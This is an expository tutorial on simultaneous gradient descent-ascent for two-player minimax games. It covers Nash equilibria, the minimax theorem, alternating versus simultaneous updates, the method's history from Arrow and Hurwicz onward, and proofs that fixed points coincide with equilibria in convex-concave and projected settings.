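# Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent for smooth minimax games: the update rule and its fixed points

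## Two-player minimax games and Nash equilibria

In a two-player minimax game, one player chooses x to make a shared function f(x, y) small, and the other chooses y to make it large. When x and y are real vectors and f is differentiable, each player can look for better moves by following the slope of f in their own variable. In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent (simultaneous GDA), the simplest such method, the x-player steps downhill and the y-player steps uphill, both from the same current point. We must ask separately whether a point where the steps stop is an equilibrium of the game and whether the steps ever reach it. Both answers depend on the shape of f, which is described using terms from the simpler problem of minimising one function.

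### Minimising a single function

The gradient of a function, ∇f(x), is the vector of its partial derivatives. With only one variable it is the ordinary derivative, so f(x) = ½x² has gradient x, and at x = 3 the slope is 3. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, and its negative in the direction of steepest decrease. The Hessian, ∇²f(x), is the matrix of second derivatives. It measures curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. The Hessian of ½x² is 1 everywhere, while the Hessian of cos x is −cos x, so the cosine curve bends upward in some places and downward in others.

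Gradient descent starts somewhere and repeats one step, in which η is a positive number, the step size:

x ← x − η∇f(x)

On ½x², each gradient descent step with step size η multiplies x by 1 − η. Starting from x = 4, η = ½ gives 2, 1, ½ and so on, converging to the minimum at 0. With η = 2, x alternates between −4 and 4 forever. With η = 3, x diverges, moving to −8, 16, −32 and so on.

How large a step is safe depends on how sharply the function can bend. A function is L-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved:

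‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The function ½x² is 1-smooth. The function |x| is not smooth for any L, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The function x⁴ is also not smooth for any L on the whole line, because its second derivative 12x² is unbounded. Wadia, Dandi and Jordan (2023), in *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning*, prove that with η = 1/L every step of gradient descent lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). For ½x² at x = 4, this lower bound is 8, and the step goes straight to 0, which lowers f by exactly 8.

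Steady progress downhill doesn't settle where the descent ends. It stops wherever the gradient is zero, and cos x has zero gradient at x = 0, which is a maximum. Convexity rules this out. A differentiable function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent lines:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(x′ − x) for all x and x′

If the gradient at x is zero, the second term on the right vanishes, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) for every x′. Any point where a convex function has zero gradient is therefore a global minimum. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, contrasts this with a local minimum, which is lowest only among nearby points. A function f is concave if −f is convex, so any point where a concave function has zero gradient is a global maximum.

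A convex function may still have no minimum at all. The function eˣ is convex, and it sinks towards 0 as x goes to minus infinity without ever arriving. A stronger condition excludes such cases. A function is μ-strongly convex, for some μ > 0, if it lies above not just its tangent lines but a bowl resting on each of them:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(x′ − x) + (μ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

A strongly convex function has exactly one minimum on the whole space. The function ½x² is strongly convex with μ = 1, while x⁴ is convex but too flat around zero to be strongly convex.

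These conditions also determine how fast gradient descent converges. If f is convex and L-smooth and has a minimum at x*, then T steps of size 1/L from x₁ bring f within L‖x₁ − x*‖²/(2T) of its lowest value. Wadia and colleagues report that if f is also μ-strongly convex and η is at most 2/(L + μ), each step multiplies the squared distance to x* by at most 1 − 2ημL/(μ + L). For ½x² with η = ½, this bound is ½ and the actual factor is ¼. These guarantees don't automatically carry over to games, because a game has no single quantity that both players push in the same direction.

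### The game and its equilibrium

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) describe a two-player zero-sum game in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* The x-player picks a point x from a set X, the y-player picks a point y from a set Y, and neither sees the other's choice first. The number f(x, y) is the x-player's loss and the y-player's gain, so their payoffs add up to zero. Each player chooses from a continuous range of real numbers or vectors and can always adjust a choice slightly. Rock-paper-scissors has three separate moves, so it fits this setup only if the players choose the probability of each move instead.

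A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x*, y*) such that, for every x in X and every y in Y,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*)

The right-hand inequality means that the x-player cannot get below f(x*, y*) when the y-player plays y*, and the left-hand one means that the y-player cannot get above it when the x-player plays x*. Such a pair is also called a saddle point. Calculus books use that term more loosely, for any point with zero gradient that is neither a minimum nor a maximum, and such a point need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, the function ½y² − ½x² has a calculus saddle at the origin, but 0 is the worst choice for either player when the other plays 0.

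A small example serves throughout:

f(x, y) = ½x² + 2xy − ½y², where x and y can be any real numbers

In f(x, y) = ½x² + 2xy − ½y², the x-player minimizes f and the y-player maximizes it. The first term penalizes the x-player for moving away from zero, the last term does the same for the y-player, and 2xy makes each player's best choice depend on the other's. The equilibrium is (0, 0). If y stays at 0, then f(x, 0) = ½x², which is never below f(0, 0) = 0. If x stays at 0, then f(0, y) = −½y², which is never above 0. Neither player can therefore do better by changing only their own choice.

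There is no other equilibrium. For a given y, the x-player does best at x = −2y. For a given x, the y-player does best at y = 2x. An equilibrium must satisfy both equations, so x = −4x, which gives x = 0 and y = 0.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but a change by both players can still benefit one of them. The x-player would much prefer (1, −1), where f is −2, to the equilibrium, where f is 0. But the x-player cannot get there alone, because moving to x = 1 while y stays at 0 raises f to ½. If the pair did start at (1, −1), the y-player would switch to y = 2 and raise f to 2½.

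The gradient of this f is (x + 2y, 2x − y), and its Hessian has rows (1, 2) and (2, −1). The diagonal entries, 1 and −1, are the curvatures in x and y, so f is strongly convex in x for every fixed y and strongly concave in y for every fixed x, with μ = 1 in both cases. A function that is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x is called convex-concave. As a function of both variables at once, f is neither convex nor concave, because its Hessian has eigenvalues √5 and −√5. The smoothness constant L is the largest absolute value of these eigenvalues, so L = √5.

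### The minimax theorem

A Nash equilibrium may not exist. For example, f(x, y) = x + y has none on the whole plane, because the x-player can always lower f by decreasing x and the y-player can always raise it by increasing y. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which an equilibrium must exist, based on comparing the outcomes when each player moves first.

Suppose the x-player commits to x and the y-player then replies with x in full view. The result is the largest value of f(x, y) over y, and the best commitment makes that as small as possible: min over x of max over y. If the y-player commits first instead, the result is max over y of min over x. Moving second can only help, so

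max_y min_x f(x, y) ≤ min_x max_y f(x, y)

*An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) gives a one-line proof that max_y min_x f(x, y) ≤ min_x max_y f(x, y). For any fixed y₀, f(x, y₀) ≤ max_y f(x, y) for every x, so min_x f(x, y₀) ≤ min_x max_y f(x, y). This holds for every y₀, including the one that maximizes the left-hand side.

The two sides can differ. In Calder's example, with the letters swapped so that x is again the minimising variable, f(x, y) = xy, where x can be anywhere in [−1, 1] and y is either −1 or 1. If the y-player goes first, the x-player answers with x = −y and the result is −1. If the x-player goes first, the best choice is x = 0 and the result is 0. The results differ because the y-player cannot choose 0. If y can also be anywhere in [−1, 1], both orders give 0.

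The minimax theorem gives general conditions under which the two sides are equal and f has a saddle point. In the version in *Online Learning* (2019), X and Y are convex and compact, and f is continuous and convex-concave, with a technical bound on its slopes. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and in ordinary finite-dimensional space it is compact if it is closed and bounded. John von Neumann proved the first case in 1928, for games f(x, y) = xᵀAy in which x and y are lists of probabilities.

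Calder's proof, which also assumes that X and Y have nonempty interiors, shows fairly clearly what each condition is for. For a candidate pair (x, y), Calder defines Φ(x, y) as the integral of max(0, f(x, v) − f(u, y))² over all alternatives u for the x-player and v for the y-player. Φ(x, y) is zero exactly when f(x, v) ≤ f(u, y) for all u and v. Setting u = x gives one half of the Nash inequality and setting v = y gives the other, so the zeros of Φ are the equilibria. Because f is continuous and the sets are compact, Φ has a minimum. Because the sets are convex, the line segment from the minimum point to any other pair stays within X × Y, and the convex-concave shape of f limits how Φ changes along it. A cancellation then forces the minimum value to be zero.

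When the theorem holds, neither player gains by seeing the other's move first, and the players' best first moves together form an equilibrium. Without the convex-concave condition, the order of play generally changes the result. In the running example, if the x-player moves first, the y-player replies with y = 2x and the value is (5/2)x², so the x-player's best move is x = 0. If the y-player moves first, the x-player replies with x = −2y and the value is −(5/2)y², so the y-player's best move is y = 0. Both orders end at (0, 0) with value 0.

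The theorem does not cover the running example, because the plane is not bounded. Without compactness, its conclusion can fail. For example, the function x + y is convex-concave on the plane, but its min-max is plus infinity and its max-min is minus infinity. *Square functions and the Hamming cube* (2017) gives a condition that can replace compactness when each player picks a single number from a closed convex set and f is continuous and convex-concave. The condition is that, for some pair (x₀, y₀), f(x, y₀) tends to plus infinity as x goes to infinity in any direction its set allows, and f(x₀, y) tends to minus infinity as y does the same. In the running example, (0, 0) is such a pair, since ½x² tends to plus infinity and −½y² to minus infinity. Strong convexity in x together with strong concavity in y is also sufficient, and *On gradient descent-ascent flows in metric spaces* (2025) proves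 that it guarantees exactly one saddle point without compactness.

### Minimax games in machine learning

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), x holds the weights of a generator that makes images, y holds the weights of a discriminator that tries to tell them from real images, and f is large when the discriminator succeeds. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have replaced GANs as the dominant image generators, according to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, but adversarial losses are still used to compress those steps into a few. Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, train a one-step text-to-image generator with a single adversarial objective, though the losses of their two networks are not exact opposites, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. In adversarial training, one player chooses a classifier's weights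 and the other chooses small changes to its inputs that cause mistakes. This is the most widely used way of making models robust, according to Gonçalves (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. Training language models on preferences becomes a game when the preferences are cyclic. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe three people who each rank three answers consistently, but who on average prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. No single score per answer can reproduce these preferences, so some methods look instead for a Nash equilibrium, which Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, define as a model that wins at least half the time against any rival. This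 game is convex-concave in the probabilities that the models assign to answers, but generally not in the network weights that gradient steps change. In most practical applications, f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, so the minimax theorem gives no guarantee.

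## The update rule and how it extends gradient descent

Even where the minimax theorem gives no guarantee, each player can still compute the slope of f in their own variable, as long as f is differentiable. Simultaneous GDA needs nothing else. It updates the current pair (x, y) as follows:

x_new = x − η∇x f(x, y)

y_new = y + η∇y f(x, y)

∇x f is the vector of partial derivatives of f with respect to the x-player's variables, and ∇y f is the corresponding vector for the y-player. Both gradients are evaluated at the old pair, so neither player's update depends on the other's new variables. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, call this method the de facto standard algorithm for finding Nash equilibria of smooth two-player minimax games.

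In the running example, f(x, y) = ½x² + 2xy − ½y², the gradients x + 2y and 2x − y equal 3 and 1 at (1, 1). With η = 0.1, the x-player moves to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the y-player moves to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The y-player moves away from the equilibrium at (0, 0) but toward y = 2, the best reply to x = 1.

A more compact form puts both variables into one vector z = (x, y) and both gradients into one gradient field:

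V(z) = (∇x f(x, y), −∇y f(x, y))

z_new = z − ηV(z)

Because of the minus sign inside V, subtracting ηV(z) from z performs descent for the x-player and ascent for the y-player. In the example, V(1, 1) = (3, −1), and (1, 1) − 0.1 × (3, −1) is again (0.7, 1.1). A point is fixed under the update exactly when V is zero there. Some papers use profits instead of losses and write the update as z + ηξ(z), where ξ = −V, so the derivatives of ξ also have the opposite sign from those of V.

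### Old values and new values

In code the rule takes four lines:

```
gx = grad_x(f, x, y)
gy = grad_y(f, x, y)
x = x - eta * gx
y = y + eta * gy
```

A shorter version looks equivalent, but isn't:

```
x = x - eta * grad_x(f, x, y)
y = y + eta * grad_y(f, x, y)
```

By the time the second line runs, x already holds its new value. The y-player then responds to a move that simultaneous play would have hidden, and the program runs a different algorithm, alternating GDA:

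x_new = x − η∇x f(x, y)

y_new = y + η∇y f(x_new, y)

From (1, 1) with η = 0.1, x still moves to 0.7. The y-player's gradient is now 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 instead of 1, so y moves to 1.04 instead of 1.1.

The bug is easy to miss. In the running example, the two values of y differ by η² × 2 × 3, where 2 is the strength of the interaction between the players and 3 is the x-player's gradient. The difference is 0.06 at η = 0.1 but only 0.0006 at η = 0.01. The program also doesn't crash or obviously misbehave, since alternation often helps the updates converge. Working out one step by hand with a fairly large η is a quick way to tell which algorithm a program is running.

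Alternating GDA also depends on which player moves first. If the y-player moves first from (1, 1), the pair goes to (0.68, 1.1). Here the x-player moves first unless otherwise stated.

In *Differentiable Games*, Grosse (2022) links the distinction between simultaneous and alternating updates to two methods for solving systems of linear equations. The Jacobi method updates every unknown from the old values, while the Gauss–Seidel method uses each new value as soon as it is available. Zhang and colleagues note that people who train GANs usually alternate, while most theoretical work studies simultaneous updates because they are easier to analyse. The running example gives some idea of why. With η = 0.1, a simultaneous step multiplies (x, y) by the matrix with rows (0.9, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), which is the identity minus η times a fixed matrix. An alternating step multiplies it by the matrix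 with rows (0.9, −0.2) and (0.18, 0.86), which combines two half-steps and has no such simple form.

### Gradient descent as a special case

If f(x, y) = g(x), then ∇y f is zero, so the y-player never moves and the x-player runs ordinary gradient descent on g. If f(x, y) = h(y), the x-player never moves and the y-player runs gradient ascent on h, which is the same as gradient descent on −h. If f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), the x-player runs gradient descent on g and the y-player independently runs gradient ascent on h.

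The rule extends gradient descent in a second sense, which applies to every game. For a fixed y, the x-player's move is exactly a gradient descent step on the function f(·, y), and for a fixed x, the y-player's move is a gradient ascent step on f(x, ·). Each step is meant to improve f for its player with the opponent held at the old position. In the running example, f(1, 1) = 2. If only the x-player moved, f would fall to f(0.7, 1) = 1.145. If only the y-player moved, f would rise to f(1, 1.1) = 2.095. Since both move, f falls to f(0.7, 1.1) = 1.18, despite the y-player's ascent step.

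If both players were minimizing f, the second half of V would have no minus sign. V would then be the full gradient of f, and the rule would be gradient descent on f in all the variables at once. The minimax rule differs only in that sign, but the main tool for analysing gradient descent no longer applies.

### The missing descent function

The descent inequality for gradient descent, which guarantees a drop at every step of size 1/L, makes progress easy to track and rules out going round in circles. In a minimax game, one player's step pushes f down and the other's pushes it up. To first order in η, a simultaneous step changes f by

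η(‖∇y f‖² − ‖∇x f‖²)

For an L-smooth f, this estimate is off by at most ½Lη²‖∇f‖². For small η, whether f rises or falls therefore depends on which player's gradient has the larger norm. At (1, 1) the estimate is 0.1 × (1 − 9) = −0.8, and the actual change is −0.82. At (1, −1) the gradients are −1 and 3, and a step raises f by 0.82.

Neither player stays ahead for long. Starting from (1, 1) with η = 0.1, the first six steps go as follows:

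| Step | x | y | f(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.10 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 1.02 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.29 | 0.90 | −0.87 |
| 6 | −0.44 | 0.75 | −0.84 |

At the equilibrium, f is 0. The updates take f past 0 at the third step, and f is positive again by the tenth, so the value of f alone doesn't show where to stop.

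Simultaneous GDA need not be gradient descent on any function. Gradient descent on a function φ has the form z − η∇φ(z), so if V were the gradient of some φ, simultaneous GDA would be gradient descent on φ and the descent inequality would apply to φ. The Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives of V, shows whether such a φ exists. If V = ∇φ, then J is the Hessian of φ, which is symmetric when φ has continuous second derivatives. In the running example, V = (x + 2y, −2x + y), so J has rows (1, 2) and (−2, 1). J is not symmetric, so no such φ exists.

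We can also see geometrically that the update direction −V is not the downhill direction of any function φ. At every point on the circle of radius 1 about the origin, −V has a component of 2 in the anticlockwise direction. If −V were the downhill direction of some φ, then φ would fall all the way round the circle and be lower on returning to the starting point, which is impossible because φ has only one value there.

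The same thing happens in almost every minimax game. One off-diagonal block of J holds the mixed second derivatives of f, which measure how each player's slope changes when the other moves. The other off-diagonal block holds the negative transpose of the first. J is therefore symmetric everywhere only if all the mixed derivatives are zero, in which case f has the form g(x) + h(y) and the players don't interact. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) give an example of such a game in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, f(x, y) = x² + y². There V = (2x, −2y), which is the gradient of x² − y². Any game in which V is the gradient of a single function is a potential game. This example has no equilibrium, because the y-player can increase y² without limit.

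Balduzzi and colleagues split J into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose transpose is its negative. In a two-player minimax game, the symmetric part contains each player's own curvature and the antisymmetric part contains the interaction. For the running example, the symmetric part is the identity matrix and the antisymmetric part has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). At (1, 1), the symmetric part contributes (−1, −1) to the direction −V, which points at the equilibrium. The antisymmetric part contributes (−2, 2), which is at a right angle to the direction of the equilibrium. The step of (−0.3, 0.1) is one tenth of the sum of these two vectors.

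With f(x, y) = xy, only the sideways part remains. As η shrinks towards zero, the updates of any game trace out a smooth curve, the gradient flow, whose velocity at each point is −V. For xy, that curve is a circle round the origin. It keeps returning to its starting point, so no function of (x, y) can decrease all the way along it. Some games do have a function that keeps decreasing, such as the squared distance to (0, 0) in the running example, which shrinks by 15 per cent at each step when η = 0.1. But computing that distance requires knowing the equilibrium, which the players are still looking for. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that without a single objective there is no general way to measure progress during training. Substitutes exist for GANs, such as the inception score, which measures the quality of generated images, but they find it no replacement for looking at the images.

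Almost nothing of gradient descent's orderly behaviour remains when there are more players and fewer restrictions on their goals. In a smooth game, any number of players each have their own twice-differentiable profit function, and the profits need not add up to zero. *Smooth Markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) states a lemma that every continuous dynamical system on d-dimensional space, meaning a rule that assigns a velocity to every point, arises as simultaneous gradient ascent in some smooth game. One such game gives each coordinate its own player, whose profit has a slope in that coordinate equal to the coordinate's velocity. Grosse does this for the Lorenz system, three equations famous for their chaotic solutions. The first equation makes x change at the rate a(y − x), for a constant a. A player who controls x and minimizes −a(xy − ½x²) by gradient flow moves at that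 rate, and two more players handle the other equations.

The lemma rules out a useful convergence theorem for smooth games in general, so any such theorem has to use some further property of the game, such as the convex-concave condition. The reversed sign in the off-diagonal blocks still limits which fields V a two-player minimax game can produce. For example, no choice of f gives V = (y, x), because that field belongs to a game in which both players minimize xy.

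### Variants of the update

The players may use different step sizes, α for the x-player and β for the y-player:

x_new = x − α∇x f(x, y)

y_new = y + β∇y f(x, y)

In the running example, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 move (1, 1) to (0.7, 1.2). This variant, with fixed but unequal step sizes, is usually called two-timescale GDA. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, trace it to GAN training, where the generator and the discriminator learn at different speeds. They also let α and β change from one step to the next, which makes alternating GDA a special case in which β is zero on odd steps and α is zero on even steps.

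Using fixed, unequal step sizes α for x and β for y is equivalent to rescaling the variables. If x = √α·u and y = √β·v, then simultaneous GDA on f(√α·u, √β·v) in u and v with step size 1 produces exactly the two-step-size update in x and y. Rescaling preserves the equilibria but changes the relative strength of the curvatures and the interaction, which can change how the updates behave.

How much unequal step sizes matter depends on the game. In *Smooth Markets*, Balduzzi and colleagues compare two small games under slightly noisy gradients. In one, the interaction between the players is zero-sum, and cutting the second player's step size to an eighth barely changes the behaviour. In the other, the second player ignores the first, and after the same cut the first player can't stay near the equilibrium for long. So the zero-sum structure, which causes the circling, also seems to make the players'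 behaviour somewhat less sensitive to badly matched step sizes.

Machine learning programs usually estimate ∇f from a small random sample at each step, because computing it over the whole dataset is slow. The update then becomes z − η(V(z) + noise), where the noise averages to zero. At an equilibrium V is zero but the noise generally isn't, so the noise keeps moving the players away. A fixed point of the exact rule is then only a point where the average step is zero. The sideways push can greatly amplify the effect of the noise. In *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics*, Holding and Lestas (2017) study the continuous-time version for convex-concave functions and find that arbitrarily small noise can make the variance grow without bound where convergence to a saddle point is not guaranteed.

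When the players must keep x in a set X and y in a set Y, a plain gradient step can land outside. Projected GDA then moves each player to the nearest allowed point:

x_new = P_X(x − η∇x f(x, y))

y_new = P_Y(y + η∇y f(x, y))

Here X and Y are closed and convex, and P_X(x) is the point of X nearest to x. If the running example required x ≥ 0.8, the first step would end at (0.8, 1.1) instead of (0.7, 1.1). When variables must not be negative, projection replaces every negative entry with zero. With projection, the updates can also stop at a point where the gradient is not zero. For example, a player who minimizes f(x) = x over x ≥ 0 steps from 0 to −η, and projection returns them to 0.

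### Origins in economics and early computing

The method grew out of attempts to solve games and planning problems by letting a system run until it settled. *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949), a RAND Corporation memorandum, presented several systems of differential and difference equations whose steady states solve a matrix game, in which each player has finitely many moves. *Solutions of Games by Differential Equations* (Brown and von Neumann, 1950) gave a new proof that every two-person zero-sum game of this kind has a value and good strategies.

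The gradient rule appears in another RAND memorandum, *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, where Arrow and Hurwicz (1951) call it "the intuitively natural method". One player moves up the gradient in their own variable, and the other moves down the gradient in theirs. Arrow and Hurwicz work in continuous time, keep all variables non-negative, and have X maximize and Y minimize, the reverse of the roles here. They already note that this "naive" method oscillates when the payoff is linear in both variables, citing a 1949 memorandum by the economist Paul Samuelson.

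They wanted to maximize one function subject to constraints. In their game, X holds the variables of the original problem and Y holds one multiplier per constraint, which rises while the constraint is violated. The payoff is always linear in Y, so if the original problem were also linear, the game would be exactly the oscillating case. They needed curvature in X to avoid this, so they raised the constraint functions to a power greater than one. With that curvature and some further conditions, they proved that X converges from every starting point close enough to the saddle point.

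Arrow and Hurwicz also interpret the method as a model of a planned economy. Each plant manager expands an activity at a rate equal to its marginal social value minus its marginal cost, and each price-fixing authority adjusts a price according to excess demand. Arrow and Hurwicz stress that this process is decentralized, since a manager needs to know only the announced prices and values and the plant's own technology. Simultaneous GDA is decentralized in the same way, because each player uses only their own gradient at the current point.

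Kose (1956), in *Solutions of Saddle Value Problems by Differential Equations*, implemented the idea in an electronic analog computer built to solve such problems. *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation* (2019) credits Kose and Hirofumi Uzawa with a theorem that the continuous-time method, modified to keep variables non-negative, converges to a saddle point of a strictly convex-concave function if one exists.

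Later papers usually date the method to 1958, when Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa published the book *Studies in Linear and Non-Linear Programming*. Holding and Lestas credit them with introducing the dynamics, and Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-convex Smooth Games*, cite the book for the gradient method in games. The book treats the method mostly in continuous time, but in the tenth chapter, *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, Uzawa gives a step-by-step version, which he calls the Arrow–Hurwicz gradient method, as a pair of difference equations. The equations evaluate both gradients at the old point and set any entry that would turn negative to zero. Apart from the swapped roles of the players, this is projected simultaneous GDA.

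In Uzawa's theorem, the squared distance to the set of saddle points takes the place of the missing descent function. The theorem assumes that the function to be maximized is strictly concave, the constraint functions are concave, and some allowed point satisfies every constraint with strict inequality. Then for any starting point and any tolerance, a small enough step size makes the squared distance fall at every step until it is within the tolerance, and keeps it there. Because the step size depends on the tolerance, the theorem guarantees that the iterates get close to a saddle point, but not that they reach one.

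By the 1970s, it was well known that the gradient method needs stricter conditions to converge for saddle-point problems than for minimization. In *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*, Korpelevich calls it one of the simplest and most natural methods for both. Korpelevich writes that it always converges for the most important classes of minimization problems, but that for saddle points it needs "extremely rigid assumptions", such as strong convexity in one variable and strong concavity in the other.

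## Why fixed points are Nash equilibria in convex-concave games

If f is differentiable and convex-concave, x and y can be any real vectors, and η > 0, then a point (x*, y*) is a fixed point of simultaneous GDA exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of f. These conditions are much weaker than the strict ones Korpelevich describes for convergence.

The theorem doesn't require f to be L-smooth for any L, so it covers x⁴ − y⁴. It also doesn't require f to be jointly convex or jointly concave in x and y, and the running example is neither.

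### The proof

A point z* is fixed when z* − ηV(z*) = z*, which means ηV(z*) = 0. Since η is not zero, this happens exactly when V(z*) = 0, so both ∇x f and ∇y f are zero at (x*, y*).

Now hold y at y*. The x-player faces the convex function f(·, y*), which has zero gradient at x*. By the tangent inequality that defines convexity, x* is therefore a global minimum:

f(x, y*) ≥ f(x*, y*) for every x

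In the same way, the y-player faces the concave function f(x*, ·), and y* is a global maximum:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) for every y

Together these two lines are the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

For the converse, let (x*, y*) be a Nash equilibrium. If ∇x f(x*, y*) were not zero, the x-player could lower f by taking a short enough step against the gradient, which contradicts the equilibrium. The same argument applied to the y-player gives ∇y f(x*, y*) = 0. Hence V = 0, and the update leaves the point unchanged. This half of the proof does not use convexity. It needs only short steps, so it also holds for a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by a small change to their own variable. Jin and colleagues state it in that form.

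In the running example, V = (x + 2y, −2x + y). Setting V to zero gives two linear equations whose only solution is the origin, so the origin is the only equilibrium. For a bilinear game f(x, y) = xᵀBy, V = (By, −Bᵀx), so the equilibria are the pairs (x, y) with By = 0 and Bᵀx = 0. When f(x, y) = xy, the only such pair is the origin. It is both a fixed point and an equilibrium, but simultaneous GDA moves away from it from any other starting point.

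The proof also works for a negative η, which makes both players step in the wrong direction. So the theorem identifies the fixed points, but gives no reason to expect the updates to converge to them.

### Without convexity

The function f(x, y) = −x² − y² is concave in y but not convex in x. Since V = (−2x, 2y), the point (0, 0) is a fixed point. The y-player cannot gain by moving, since f(0, y) = −y² is largest at y = 0. But f(x, 0) = −x² is also largest at x = 0, which makes 0 the x-player's worst choice. Moving to x = 1 lowers f from 0 to −1. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because the x-player can always lower f by increasing |x|.

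When the game is not convex-concave, a fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium, but every Nash equilibrium is still a fixed point. The solutions of V = 0 therefore include all the equilibria, but each solution must be checked separately to see whether it is one. *Distributed Methods with Compressed Communication for Solving Variational Inequalities, with Theoretical Guarantees* (2021) likewise states that V = 0 characterizes saddle points when the function is convex-concave, and only stationary points otherwise.

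A fixed point can be a Nash equilibrium even when the game is not convex-concave, because the proof only needs f(·, y*) to be convex and f(x*, ·) to be concave. For f(x, y) = x² cos y − y², these two functions are x² and −y² at the origin, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium, although f is not convex in x when y = π. The same game has another fixed point at x = √(3π), y = 3π/2, or about (3.07, 4.71), which is not a Nash equilibrium. The x-player can't change f there because cos y = 0, but the y-player can raise it from −22.2 to 9.4 by moving to y = 0.

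### With constraints

Let f(x, y) = x − y, with x and y both between 0 and 1. The x-player minimizes x and the y-player maximizes −y, so both choose 0. The equilibrium is (0, 0), since f(0, y) = −y ≤ 0 ≤ x = f(x, 0). But V = (1, 1) everywhere, so the plain update moves (0, 0) to (−η, −η), outside the square.

When the players are restricted to an allowed set, a Nash equilibrium need not be a fixed point of the plain update. Any allowed point where V = 0 is still an equilibrium, by the tangent inequalities. An equilibrium in the interior of the allowed set still has V = 0, because each player can take short steps in every direction. *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria* (Vater, Foglia and colleagues, 2025) restricts its first-order conditions to interior equilibria for this reason.

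With projected GDA, the fixed points are again exactly the Nash equilibria. At (0, 0), the gradient step leads to (−η, −η), and the projection returns both coordinates to 0. No other point of the square is fixed, because any coordinate above 0 decreases.

For closed convex sets X and Y, the fixed points of projected GDA are the solutions of a variational inequality. Writing ⟨a, b⟩ for the dot product a·b, this is the condition

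⟨V(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every allowed z = (x, y)

In the example, the condition at z* = (0, 0) is x + y ≥ 0, which holds on the whole square. At z* = (1, 1), it is (x − 1) + (y − 1) ≥ 0, which fails everywhere on the square except at (1, 1).

A point p of a closed convex set is the nearest one to u exactly when ⟨u − p, z − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in the set. This means that the direction from p to u makes an angle of at least 90° with every direction from p into the set. If some angle were smaller, a short move from p in that direction would reach a point closer to u. A point z* is fixed under projected GDA when it is the nearest allowed point to u = z* − ηV(z*). Substituting this u and p = z* gives −η⟨V(z*), z − z*⟩ ≤ 0, and dividing by −η gives the variational inequality. The argument works for any positive step size, as *On the Exponential Stability of Projected Primal-Dual Dynamics on a Riemannian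 Manifold* (2019) also states. The sign of η now matters, because with a negative η the projected update on the unit square would stop at (1, 1), where either player could do better by moving alone to 0.

When f is convex-concave, (x*, y*) satisfies the variational inequality exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Setting y = y* in the inequality leaves ∇x f(x*, y*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in X, and the tangent inequality then gives f(x, y*) ≥ f(x*, y*). Setting x = x* similarly gives f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) for every feasible y. Conversely, suppose that (x*, y*) is an equilibrium. If ∇x f(x*, y*)·(x − x*) were negative for some x in X, a short step from x* towards that x would lower f and, because X is convex, stay in X. This would contradict equilibrium, so the term is nonnegative. The corresponding term for the y-player is nonnegative by the same argument, and adding the two gives the variational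 inequality. The converse again doesn't require f to be convex-concave, so every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of projected GDA even without that assumption.

Without constraints, we can choose z = z* − V(z*). The variational inequality then becomes −‖V(z*)‖² ≥ 0, so V(z*) = 0, which recovers the original theorem.

The running example with the constraint x ≥ 0.8 falls between the two cases. Its equilibrium is (0.8, 1.6). The y-player gives the best reply y = 2x, while the x-player would lower x to −3.2 if the constraint allowed it. At the equilibrium, V = (4, 0), and the variational inequality is 4(x − 0.8) ≥ 0. The x-player's slope can be positive because the constraint prevents x from decreasing. The y-player can move in either direction, so its slope must be zero.

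### Existence is a separate matter

If x and y can be any real numbers, gradient descent-ascent on f(x, y) = x − y has no fixed point, because every step lowers both x and y by η. The game also has no Nash equilibrium, so the theorem holds trivially.

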